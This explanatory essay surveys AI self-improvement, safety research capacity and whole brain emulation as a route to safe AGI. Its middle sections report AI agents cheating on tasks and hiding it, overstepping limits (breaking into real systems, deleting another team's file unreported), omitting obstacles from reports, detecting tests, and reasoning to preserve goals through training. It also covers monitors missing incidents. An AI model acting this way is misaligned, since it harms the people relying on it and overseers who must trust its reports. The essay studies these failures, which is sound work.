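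So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Progress has taken large companies and many small improvements, and in May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found that models anyone can download were only about four months behind the best closed ones. But Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens once AI does the research itself, and there is still little evidence about that. Information may also leak less than Hanson hoped, because companies use their new models internally before outsiders see them.

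Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether accelerating AI progress requires an AI that improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described AI development as a process that many specialised systems could gradually automate. One might write code, another design tests, and a third compare the results. AI would then improve faster and faster without any single system rewriting itself or having plans for its own future.

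Companies now use AI models to help write the software that trains their successors, without the models changing their own networks. The early worry about whether an AI's goals would survive self-modification then becomes a worry about whether each new model acquires good goals in training. The danger remains even without a self-modifying agent, because a model with bad goals could sabotage the training of the next one.

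### What AI was doing in 2026

The clearest figures come from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The second figure is a better measure of how close AI is to improving itself, because even when AI writes the code, people may still have to decide what to write and whether it works. OpenAI and Google describe AI as part of nearly all their technical work, but give no comparable percentages.

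In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called it the automated research intern he had wanted, which suggests that it probably still needs people to choose its projects.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and uses those times as the tasks' lengths. It then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. This length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. If that continues, AI will be able to do projects that take people several months by the middle of 2028.

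Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was before AI wrote much of Anthropic's code, so the feedback loop of AI improving AI is unlikely to have caused the change. Epoch links the faster progress to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

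### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, and assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. For progress to keep accelerating, a gain of 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which means each point would have to raise it by about 15 per cent.

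The actual gain per point appears to be lower than a self-sustaining loop would need. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero, so a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point. A self-sustaining loop would have needed roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

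People also disagree about how much faster engineers speed up AI progress overall. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. If that guess is right and the engineers' answers were accurate, progress should already have been close to twice as fast. Such surveys cannot settle the question, because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

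### Which parts still need people?

AI has largely taken over writing code, and it can run and improve experiments with a clear score. Models generally beat human experts on optimisation problems, even when the experts have 8 to 40 hours. They are also getting better at research decisions. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next with its researchers' choices, and Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

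Work without a clear score still depends on people, although AI can attempt a whole research project. Lu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in March 2026 that their automated system had generated ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. But Trehan and Chopra, who studied four attempts at autonomous research in 2026, found weaknesses in both generating good ideas and carrying them out. Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks does not always make real work faster, and that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. Cheating and misreporting are serious weaknesses in a system that is supposed to judge its own improvements.

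Hard debugging is another gap. GPT-6 Astra failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that real research has ambiguous goals, and that it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. People also still supervise the AI systems, build the data centres and decide which models to train.

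A small amount of human work can slow a whole project. If AI did 80 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only five times as fast. But people can move to the work that remains. Eth and Davidson note that if AI did 95 per cent of the tasks, all the researchers could work on the other 5 per cent, giving it 20 times as much human effort as before.

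Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In a METR survey in August 2025, AI experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would be three times as fast by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. These estimates are compatible with Clark's, because an AI might build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

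## Is safety research keeping pace?

Safety research would be in time if, before anyone built AI powerful enough to escape human control, researchers had a method that worked on systems more capable than their makers, researchers had good evidence that it worked, and the leading developer used it. The method would help little if only the second-best company used it. As of December 2026, researchers can reduce many known kinds of bad behaviour in current models, but they cannot yet show that their methods will work on much more capable ones.

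### People and money

Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field since 2022, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The estimates are least reliable for the large AI companies, because outsiders cannot see how those companies divide their staff.

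Counts of the people making AI more capable are cruder. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon afterwards worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated that there were roughly 100,000, compared with about 300 alignment researchers. He noted that 30,000 people had attended a single machine-learning conference. The ratio probably exaggerates the imbalance at the leading companies, since many of the 100,000 worked on narrower uses of machine learning. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used software to sort research papers by topic and found that about 2 per cent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety.

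Spending is harder to compare. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions making AI more capable. That figure is now too old to be very useful, and much of today's safety research happens inside companies that do not report its cost separately.

The number of human researchers will matter less if AI can do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, put the cost of an AI alignment researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. The most important input might then be how much of its computing power a company gives to safety. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers once AI reached expert level. One per cent of those chips could do the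 work of 200,000 researchers, over 300 times as many as McAleese counted.

### What tests show about current models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low for the models the company had in mid-July, up from "very low" in its previous report.

The argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at evading Anthropic's checks on their behaviour. If so, the absence of any observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it. If someone initially puts the chance that a model is severely misaligned at 10 per cent, and the checks would catch this nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If the checks would catch it only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 7 per cent. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that models may be better at concealment,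 and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, as the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

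If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that reassurance will not last as the models improve. METR found signs of this in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

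METR had also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. So the typical failure so far is closer to cheating on an assigned task than to Yudkowsky's scenario of a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware.

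Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written when it knew of three of these incidents, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

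The security company Gray Swan measures a milder version of the same problem, known as reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, tests 20 models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The rates below are averages over the 25 scenarios.

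| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is encouraging for the third condition, because those two companies also have the strongest public models. A rate near 1 per cent shows that frequent cheating on ordinary tasks is avoidable. But an agent doing 1,000 tasks a week at that rate would still cheat about ten times a week. Several models that anyone can download were also among those that cheated most often.

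Cheating seems to be more common on hard tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity problems. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the institute points out that cheating also undermines tests of what a model can do, because a model may appear to have solved a problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

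In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and the two scored about the same on most of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

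In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the similar scores as a sign of losing ground, because he expects the problem to get harder and the tests to get more misleading. Equal scores from a more capable model would be good news if the tests measured the same thing both times. They may not have, because OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

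In October 2026, the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it inferred its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The early writers had predicted that a capable AI would try to keep its goals, and this is a small example of a model reasoning that way.

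Behavioural tests have trouble distinguishing a model with good goals from one that behaves well because it suspects a test. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, might be able to distinguish them. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced that the company's interpretability team would focus less on explaining networks fully and more on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already used tools for this in its monitoring. But the team did not think these tools were reliable enough to be a main safeguard, so evidence from inside models will probably stay partial for some time.

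### Having AI do the research

The leading plan for keeping up is to have AI do much of the alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leading the work. Leike has since moved to Anthropic. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself.

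The study by Chen and colleagues is the clearest test so far. They chose ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief), and set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct them in small models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The work on each failure went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five other agents each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
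3. A monitoring AI read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. Each approved method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
5. The agents posted their results for one another to read and started again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

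Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests that agents no longer need much direction on problems like these.

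A smaller experiment comes closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, working on all ten failures at once. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. Chen and colleagues report that the best one used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already had some training on alignment data, and the two models are only two points apart on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could align a successor far more capable than itself.

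### Must the helper already be trustworthy?

The main objection to this plan is that it is circular. An AI with bad goals could do alignment research badly on purpose, so people would have to align the AI before they could rely on its help with alignment. Soares and Fallenstein made a similar objection in 2014.

The usual reply, which Leike has defended since his time at OpenAI, is that checking research is easier than producing it. A computer-checked proof is the ideal case, because a small program can verify every step and nobody has to trust the mathematician or AI that wrote it. Alignment research with a clear score has some of this advantage. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to copy the format of the tests or disguise a forbidden plan,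 but none of those attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

Much alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a model is safe overall or which lines of research deserve more resources. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research on such tasks will contain errors that nobody notices, even if the AI is honest and trying to help. For example, fifty studies might all find that a model has no hidden aims, but if the model recognised the test that all fifty used, the last 49 would add very little. People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis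 and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find.

Their argument doesn't depend on deception, so an honest AI helper would not be enough to answer it. METR's findings also suggest that AI is weakest at the kind of work the argument is about. In its tests, when progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement.

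An automated check at Anthropic has already missed something important. Anthropic first looked for the break-ins by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which staff found while gathering material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Reassuringly, this wider search found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

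Working in small steps, as Shulman proposed, could reduce the circularity. The Sonnet experiment is an early version of such a step. But small risks add up. If each of twenty steps had a 98 per cent chance of success, the chance of all twenty succeeding would be only 67 per cent, unless people noticed and corrected failures along the way.

Optimistic researchers have a stronger case than they did a few years ago. Once researchers have a good test for a failure, AI agents can often reduce it within days, with little loss in the model's general abilities. The companies with the strongest models also have the lowest rates of cheating by their models. And if Christiano is right that AI will be able to help with safety research in time, researchers do not yet need a method that works on superintelligence.

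Their case is weakest for failures that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure has no benchmark for agents to work on. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes and alignment might improve more slowly than capability. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI will have, using what researchers knew about earlier generations. Researchers could test this now on existing models by checking its predictions against the failures that later appeared.

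## Would emulating human brains be safer than designing an AI?

Alignment researchers have to give good goals to a new kind of mind and then check whether it has them. Whole brain emulation would start from a familiar kind of mind, a human one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach augmentation. *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online reading guide to his book, describes it as making an acceptable mind more intelligent instead of designing good motives from scratch.

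The idea appealed to many people who feared unfriendly AI. In a 2011 abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute reported that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a more recent workshop whose participants rated emulation as potentially the most valuable way for neuroscience to help with AI safety, but also the least feasible. Neither group had a human emulation to study, so the reasons for their votes matter more than the votes themselves.

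### The case for emulation

Salamon and Carl Shulman gave their reasons in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk at a 2011 conference on AGI that MIRI (2014) later published. They have in mind a copy so exact that it keeps a person's behaviour, goals and even voice, and they call such copies a relatively known quantity. People have long experience of what tempts human beings and which institutions keep them honest, so a project could choose its candidates and write its rules before the first emulation existed. For example, it could bar emulated researchers from running an experiment without the approval of two others. The designers of an AI may not know what kind of mind their rules have to restrain until it is nearly finished.

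In an online discussion, Shulman added that the makers of a designed AI can trade safety for speed, because a system can be very capable and still have bad motives. He expected any emulation that worked to have motives fairly close to the original person's, since the same detailed copying produces both the abilities and the motives. A hurried project might accept some damage to the emulated brain, but he thought this would do less harm than rushing the design of an AI.

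The most striking part of the case concerns time. Salamon and Shulman point out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. Suppose that a project with the same lead reaches emulation first, and has enough hardware to run its emulations at a thousand times human speed. Then

4 calendar years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

in which to design careful safety measures. An emulated researcher would live through a year in less than nine hours.

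The emulations would think faster, though their experiments would not speed up. A three-month training run would seem to them to last 250 years. Salamon and Shulman count this as an advantage. They mention Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, because faster computers make dangerous AI easier to build. Emulations would speed up along with computers, so to them computers would never seem to get faster. They could follow an experimental AI closely as it ran, and would have more reason to work out a theory than to try things by brute force. That suits the mathematical research MIRI had in mind, but today's alignment research depends heavily on training and testing models.

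The calculation also assumes that nobody steals the technology. If a rival copied the software after a month, the leader would have a head start of about 80 subjective years, and both projects would then run at the higher speed. The thousandfold figure is also in doubt. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo from 2026, puts the likely speed of emulations at up to about five times human speed. At that rate, four years would provide at most about 20 subjective years, too few for even one of the 25-year pieces in Soares's example.

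### Bostrom's doubts

Bostrom (2014) examines emulation at more length in *Superintelligence* and is less sure that it would help. *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the reading guide, lists three benefits people expect from emulation, along with Bostrom's replies.

One argument that emulation would be safer is that people understand how human minds perform. Bostrom answers that they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and that designers can build an AI to be understandable. His second point is weaker now, because developers train their models instead of designing them.

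Another expected benefit is that emulations would inherit human values. Bostrom doubts that human nature is a good template, and he suspects that an emulation may need to be more accurate to preserve a person's values than to do useful work. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, he predicts that a cruder kind of emulation would come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". If so, Shulman is wrong to expect any emulation that works at all to have roughly the right motives.

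Some medical evidence supports Bostrom on this point. According to the 2026 memo, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while antidepressants change how people process emotion and small genetic differences affect how they think. An emulation with slight errors in the rules for how its neurons change might therefore be coherent and able to work, but differ from the original in personality and self-control. For example, an emulated accountant might still keep accurate books but become willing to cheat clients.

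The last expected benefit is a slower take-off, meaning a slower rise from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it. Emulations would probably use computing power less efficiently than a designed AI, so they would have less spare hardware to exploit immediately. They might also surpass people only in speed and number. Bostrom finds neither argument conclusive, and he worries that a slower take-off would make several rival powers more likely to emerge. *Superintelligence 27* adds that emulation might arrive abruptly, because a half-finished emulation may be of little use, while a finished one could be copied at once into a large workforce.

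Emulation can't easily provide both of the last two benefits. If emulation works completely or not at all, the first emulations should have the right motives but will arrive suddenly. If crude emulations come first, people will have more warning, but the crude emulations' motives will be less reliable.

### Meeting the danger twice

Even a perfect emulation would not remove the need for friendly AI. If human researchers can design an AGI, emulated researchers can design one faster. Salamon and Shulman therefore say that a world of emulations is "not a stable state" and ends either in AGI or in a lasting halt to AGI research. Humanity would first have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI, which Bostrom calls the second transition. He considers AI ultimately the more powerful technology.

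He gives several reasons why the second transition might be less dangerous than developing AI without emulations. The new AI would have less of an advantage because it would face a large population of fast emulated minds. Its overseers would be closer to it in ability, and if they were more intelligent than people today, they might be better at solving the remaining problems. The project that led in emulation might also have extended its lead enough to develop AI without much interference.

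Emulations would have to make AI much safer to be worth the extra danger they bring. Suppose, to use invented figures, that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. If emulations cut the risk from AI to 20 per cent, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, which is hardly better than the 70 per cent chance without them. If they cut it to 10 per cent, the chance rises to 81 per cent.

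Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the total is unclear once the second is included. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who

- doubts that people will solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence;
- worries relatively little about brain-like AI, a second transition or a world of several rival powers;
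- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time;
- wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

Timing matters because speeding up work on emulation is useful only if it could change which technology arrives first. If emulation were going to come first anyway, speeding it up would only reduce the time to prepare. If AI were far ahead, as it now appears to be, a modest speedup would not let emulation catch up.

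### Would an emulated person stay good?

Human motives include cruelty and a love of power. Salamon and Shulman say only that emulations would "maybe" care about keeping people alive, and illustrate the drawback of human values with a picture of marching soldiers. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* also mentions aggression and power-seeking, but argues that emulations need only be safer than the other ways of reaching AGI. That standard is fair, because a flawed human mind could still be safer than a designed mind whose goals nobody can check.

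A project could try to emulate unusually good people. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Eth's argument that emulation is probably the best path to safe AGI, especially if the brains belong to particularly moral humans. But the review warns that an emulated brain may be less moral than the original, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. An honest person has lived among people of roughly equal power who could notice and punish a theft. Nobody knows how the same person would behave if they could think a thousand times faster than anyone policing them and make a million copies of themselves.

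*A world of competing human emulations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more confident. It treats emulation as proof that a more capable mind can stay aligned with a less capable one, because most people would not want to harm the person they had been copied from. It proposes emulating more than ten people at first, and perhaps everyone eventually, so that the decent ones could restrain the rest. A reader objected that large differences in power have always led to abuse and that emulation would allow larger ones than ever. Numbers help only if the emulated people have similar amounts of computing power, because one bad person with most of the chips could make enough copies of themselves to outnumber the others.

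Even a good person's values change with experience. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through a century in about five weeks, and the people who chose it would then be dealing with someone shaped by that unfamiliar life. The essay replies that people usually approve of how their values have changed. Another reader found this unconvincing, because people judge the change by their current values, and their younger selves might have disagreed.

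Deliberate changes pose a greater danger. Salamon and Shulman compare the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that nobody can safely change one part alone. Researchers could still alter an emulated brain by trial and error, keeping and copying the versions that did best. Suppose they made a thousand altered copies of a mathematician and kept the one that proved the most theorems. If the alteration had also weakened her sympathy for other people, the test would not show it, and every later version would inherit the defect. The researchers would find it as hard to judge a more intelligent successor as the makers of a self-improving AI would, and they would be working with a brain, which nobody designed to be understood.

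The kind of people who volunteer could make this worse. Early scanning would probably destroy the brain, so the first people to agree to it might be unusually willing to take risks. Those who then experimented on copies of themselves would also have to accept that most of the changes they made would do harm.

### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, looks at what would happen if some emulations did not mind being deleted. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. It could work like this:

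1. The group saves a copy of a member at a moment when she is rested, alert and good at her job.
2. When a short task comes up, it starts a fresh copy from the saved state.
3. The copy does the task, and the group deletes her.
4. The next task gets another fresh copy, so nobody ever works while tired or bored.

Shulman thinks that this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Some people might accept the arrangement. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Someone who believes this might still refuse to be deleted while a separate copy lives on, so the survey is only weak evidence of how many people would volunteer. Others might agree to be deleted for a cause, much as soldiers risk their lives for one.

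Even if only a small minority of emulations accepted deletion, competition could make them dominant. If copying workers is cheap, Shulman expects wages to fall until they barely cover the cost of the computers the workers run on. Emulations who refused deletion would be less productive, and groups that accepted it could outbid them for hardware. Such groups could also have a military advantage. Shulman imagines a country whose surprise attack would destroy its enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of its own population. Individuals who cared about their own survival would be horrified, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies and might consider the war worthwhile.

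The same methods could also help prevent a race to build dangerous AI. Replacing each copy after a short period of work would keep its values from changing, so a government could staff a whole inspectorate with officials whose loyalties it had already tested. Shulman describes how two countries that distrust each other might enforce a treaty:

1. Each country contributes copies from its own superorganism to joint inspection teams.
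2. The teams run inside software that both countries can examine for tampering.
3. Every inspector can raise the alarm independently, but all messages are short and public, to prevent secret codes.
4. After an inspection, the countries return the team to its saved state, so that the inspectors forget any military secrets they have seen.

More countries could join until the coalition could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Emulated researchers could then take as long as they needed to design a friendly one. But Shulman notes that a government could also assign one such inspector to watch each resident, either to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. He suggests shaping the first emulations through careful selection, testing and education before competition shapes them.

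Resetting copies also conflicts with the hope of gaining 4,000 years of research. A guard can do the same job every day with no memory of the day before, but a researcher has to learn. The project could save a new copy of her after each discovery, but that copy would keep any changes in her values that came with the learning. The project therefore couldn't get centuries of original research from minds that never changed.

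### The ethics of using emulations

Many of these methods would be ordinary engineering if an emulation were only a program, but they might include killing, forced labour and medical experiments without consent if it were a person.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary case called "Emma the Emulation". Governments have banned any AI more advanced than the leading model of 2030, so researchers turn to emulation, which the ban does not cover. A company called OpenMind has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. It expects to get its first human emulation working by trial and error, adjusting the connectome (the map of the brain's neurons and their connections) and other settings. Some people in the story feel reassured because humanity has a mostly non-catastrophic record of aligning human brains. But each failed attempt might be someone who wakes up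 confused or in pain, and the company would delete her and try again. The volunteer whose brain was scanned could not know what she was agreeing to on behalf of those copies.

It is uncertain whether an emulation could suffer. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that some theories of consciousness imply that an emulation would be conscious, but that the science is far from settled. If emulations are conscious, their owners could do terrible things to them unseen on private servers. If they are not, deleting them would wrong nobody, but a world in which they had replaced biological people might contain no experience at all.

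Mistreating emulations would also be dangerous, because copies with human motives would have human reasons to rebel. *A world of competing human emulations* accepts that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over the original's life. Granting emulations the same rights as other people would remove some of their reasons to rebel, but it would also rule out much of the testing, restarting and deletion that was supposed to make them trustworthy. Salamon and Shulman recognise that moral objections might prevent the use of these methods, but they think some advantages would remain, such as a longer view of the future among people who might live for ever.

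### The opposite order

Someone can accept many of the advantages of emulation and still want friendly AI to come first. One participant in an online debate argued that a world of emulations without friendly AI would not preserve human values for long, because emulations that changed themselves to gather resources or make copies faster would replace those that did not. Shulman likewise argues that if an alteration made workers more productive, competitors would have to adopt it or lose their livelihood, even if it also made insanity more likely or changed what the workers cared about. After many rounds, the survivors might have no use for humour, friendship or happiness. A friendly AI could limit this competition from the start, so the order would matter even if the first emulations were decent people.

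*A world of competing human emulations* is more optimistic. One reader asked what would happen if company A employed only faithful emulations while company B built custom minds with vastly larger working memories and no concern for staying human. The author replied that regulation might put company B out of business, or that emulations might learn to improve themselves with almost no loss of human values. Both answers depend on the emulations cooperating before competition changes them, as Shulman's coalition would also have to.

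The argument from competition is a good reason to prefer friendly AI to emulation if both are available, but it doesn't show how to get friendly AI in time. Emulation attracted Salamon and Shulman because people might not manage that without help. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which opposes the research because of what partial progress might do for AI, accepts that a complete human emulation would be very helpful.

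### Emulated people and well-tested AI

When Salamon and Shulman gave their talk, the alternative to emulation was an AI that nobody had built, but capable models now exist for comparison. The 2026 memo argues that emulations would not obviously be more trustworthy than these models, because researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain and will have put far more effort into aligning and testing it. It suggests that an inaccurate emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane" and expresses doubt that even a perfect one would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances.

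Some of the advantages Shulman claimed for emulations belong to any mind that runs as software. Developers can already save, copy, test and restore AI models. Doing this to AI models raises fewer moral objections than doing it to emulations, though it is uncertain whether AI models can suffer. Emulations have also lost some of their advantage in understanding human values, now that language models understand those values fairly well.

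But an accurate emulation of a kind person would be kind, at least at first, while a model might only have learned how kind people talk. The tests meant to tell these apart are still weak, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest. The memo is therefore more persuasive about the faults of emulations than about the merits of tested AI. Its author guesses there is a 10 per cent chance that copies of trusted people would make the world safer in a way nothing cheaper could.

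## Could brain emulation come first, and would trying speed up dangerous AI?

Emulated people could help design a friendly AI only if they existed before a dangerous one did. To make an emulation, researchers would have to scan a brain in enough detail to see its synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, learn the rules by which neurons compute and change, and run the resulting model on a computer. Nobody has completed all three tasks for any animal. Some people who fear unfriendly AI think nobody should try, because AI developers could exploit a half-finished emulation long before it amounted to a person.

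Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, count a program as an emulation only if it behaves like the original brain for the same underlying reasons. They contrast an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would remember the event or notice that it could not.

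### How far researchers have got

The table gives the position in September 2025, mostly from the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About half | Crawling and simple responses to the surroundings |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
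| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain, only partly checked | About 1 million | Parts of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain, mostly unchecked | About 100 with one probe | All the neurons, much simplified, with guessed wiring |

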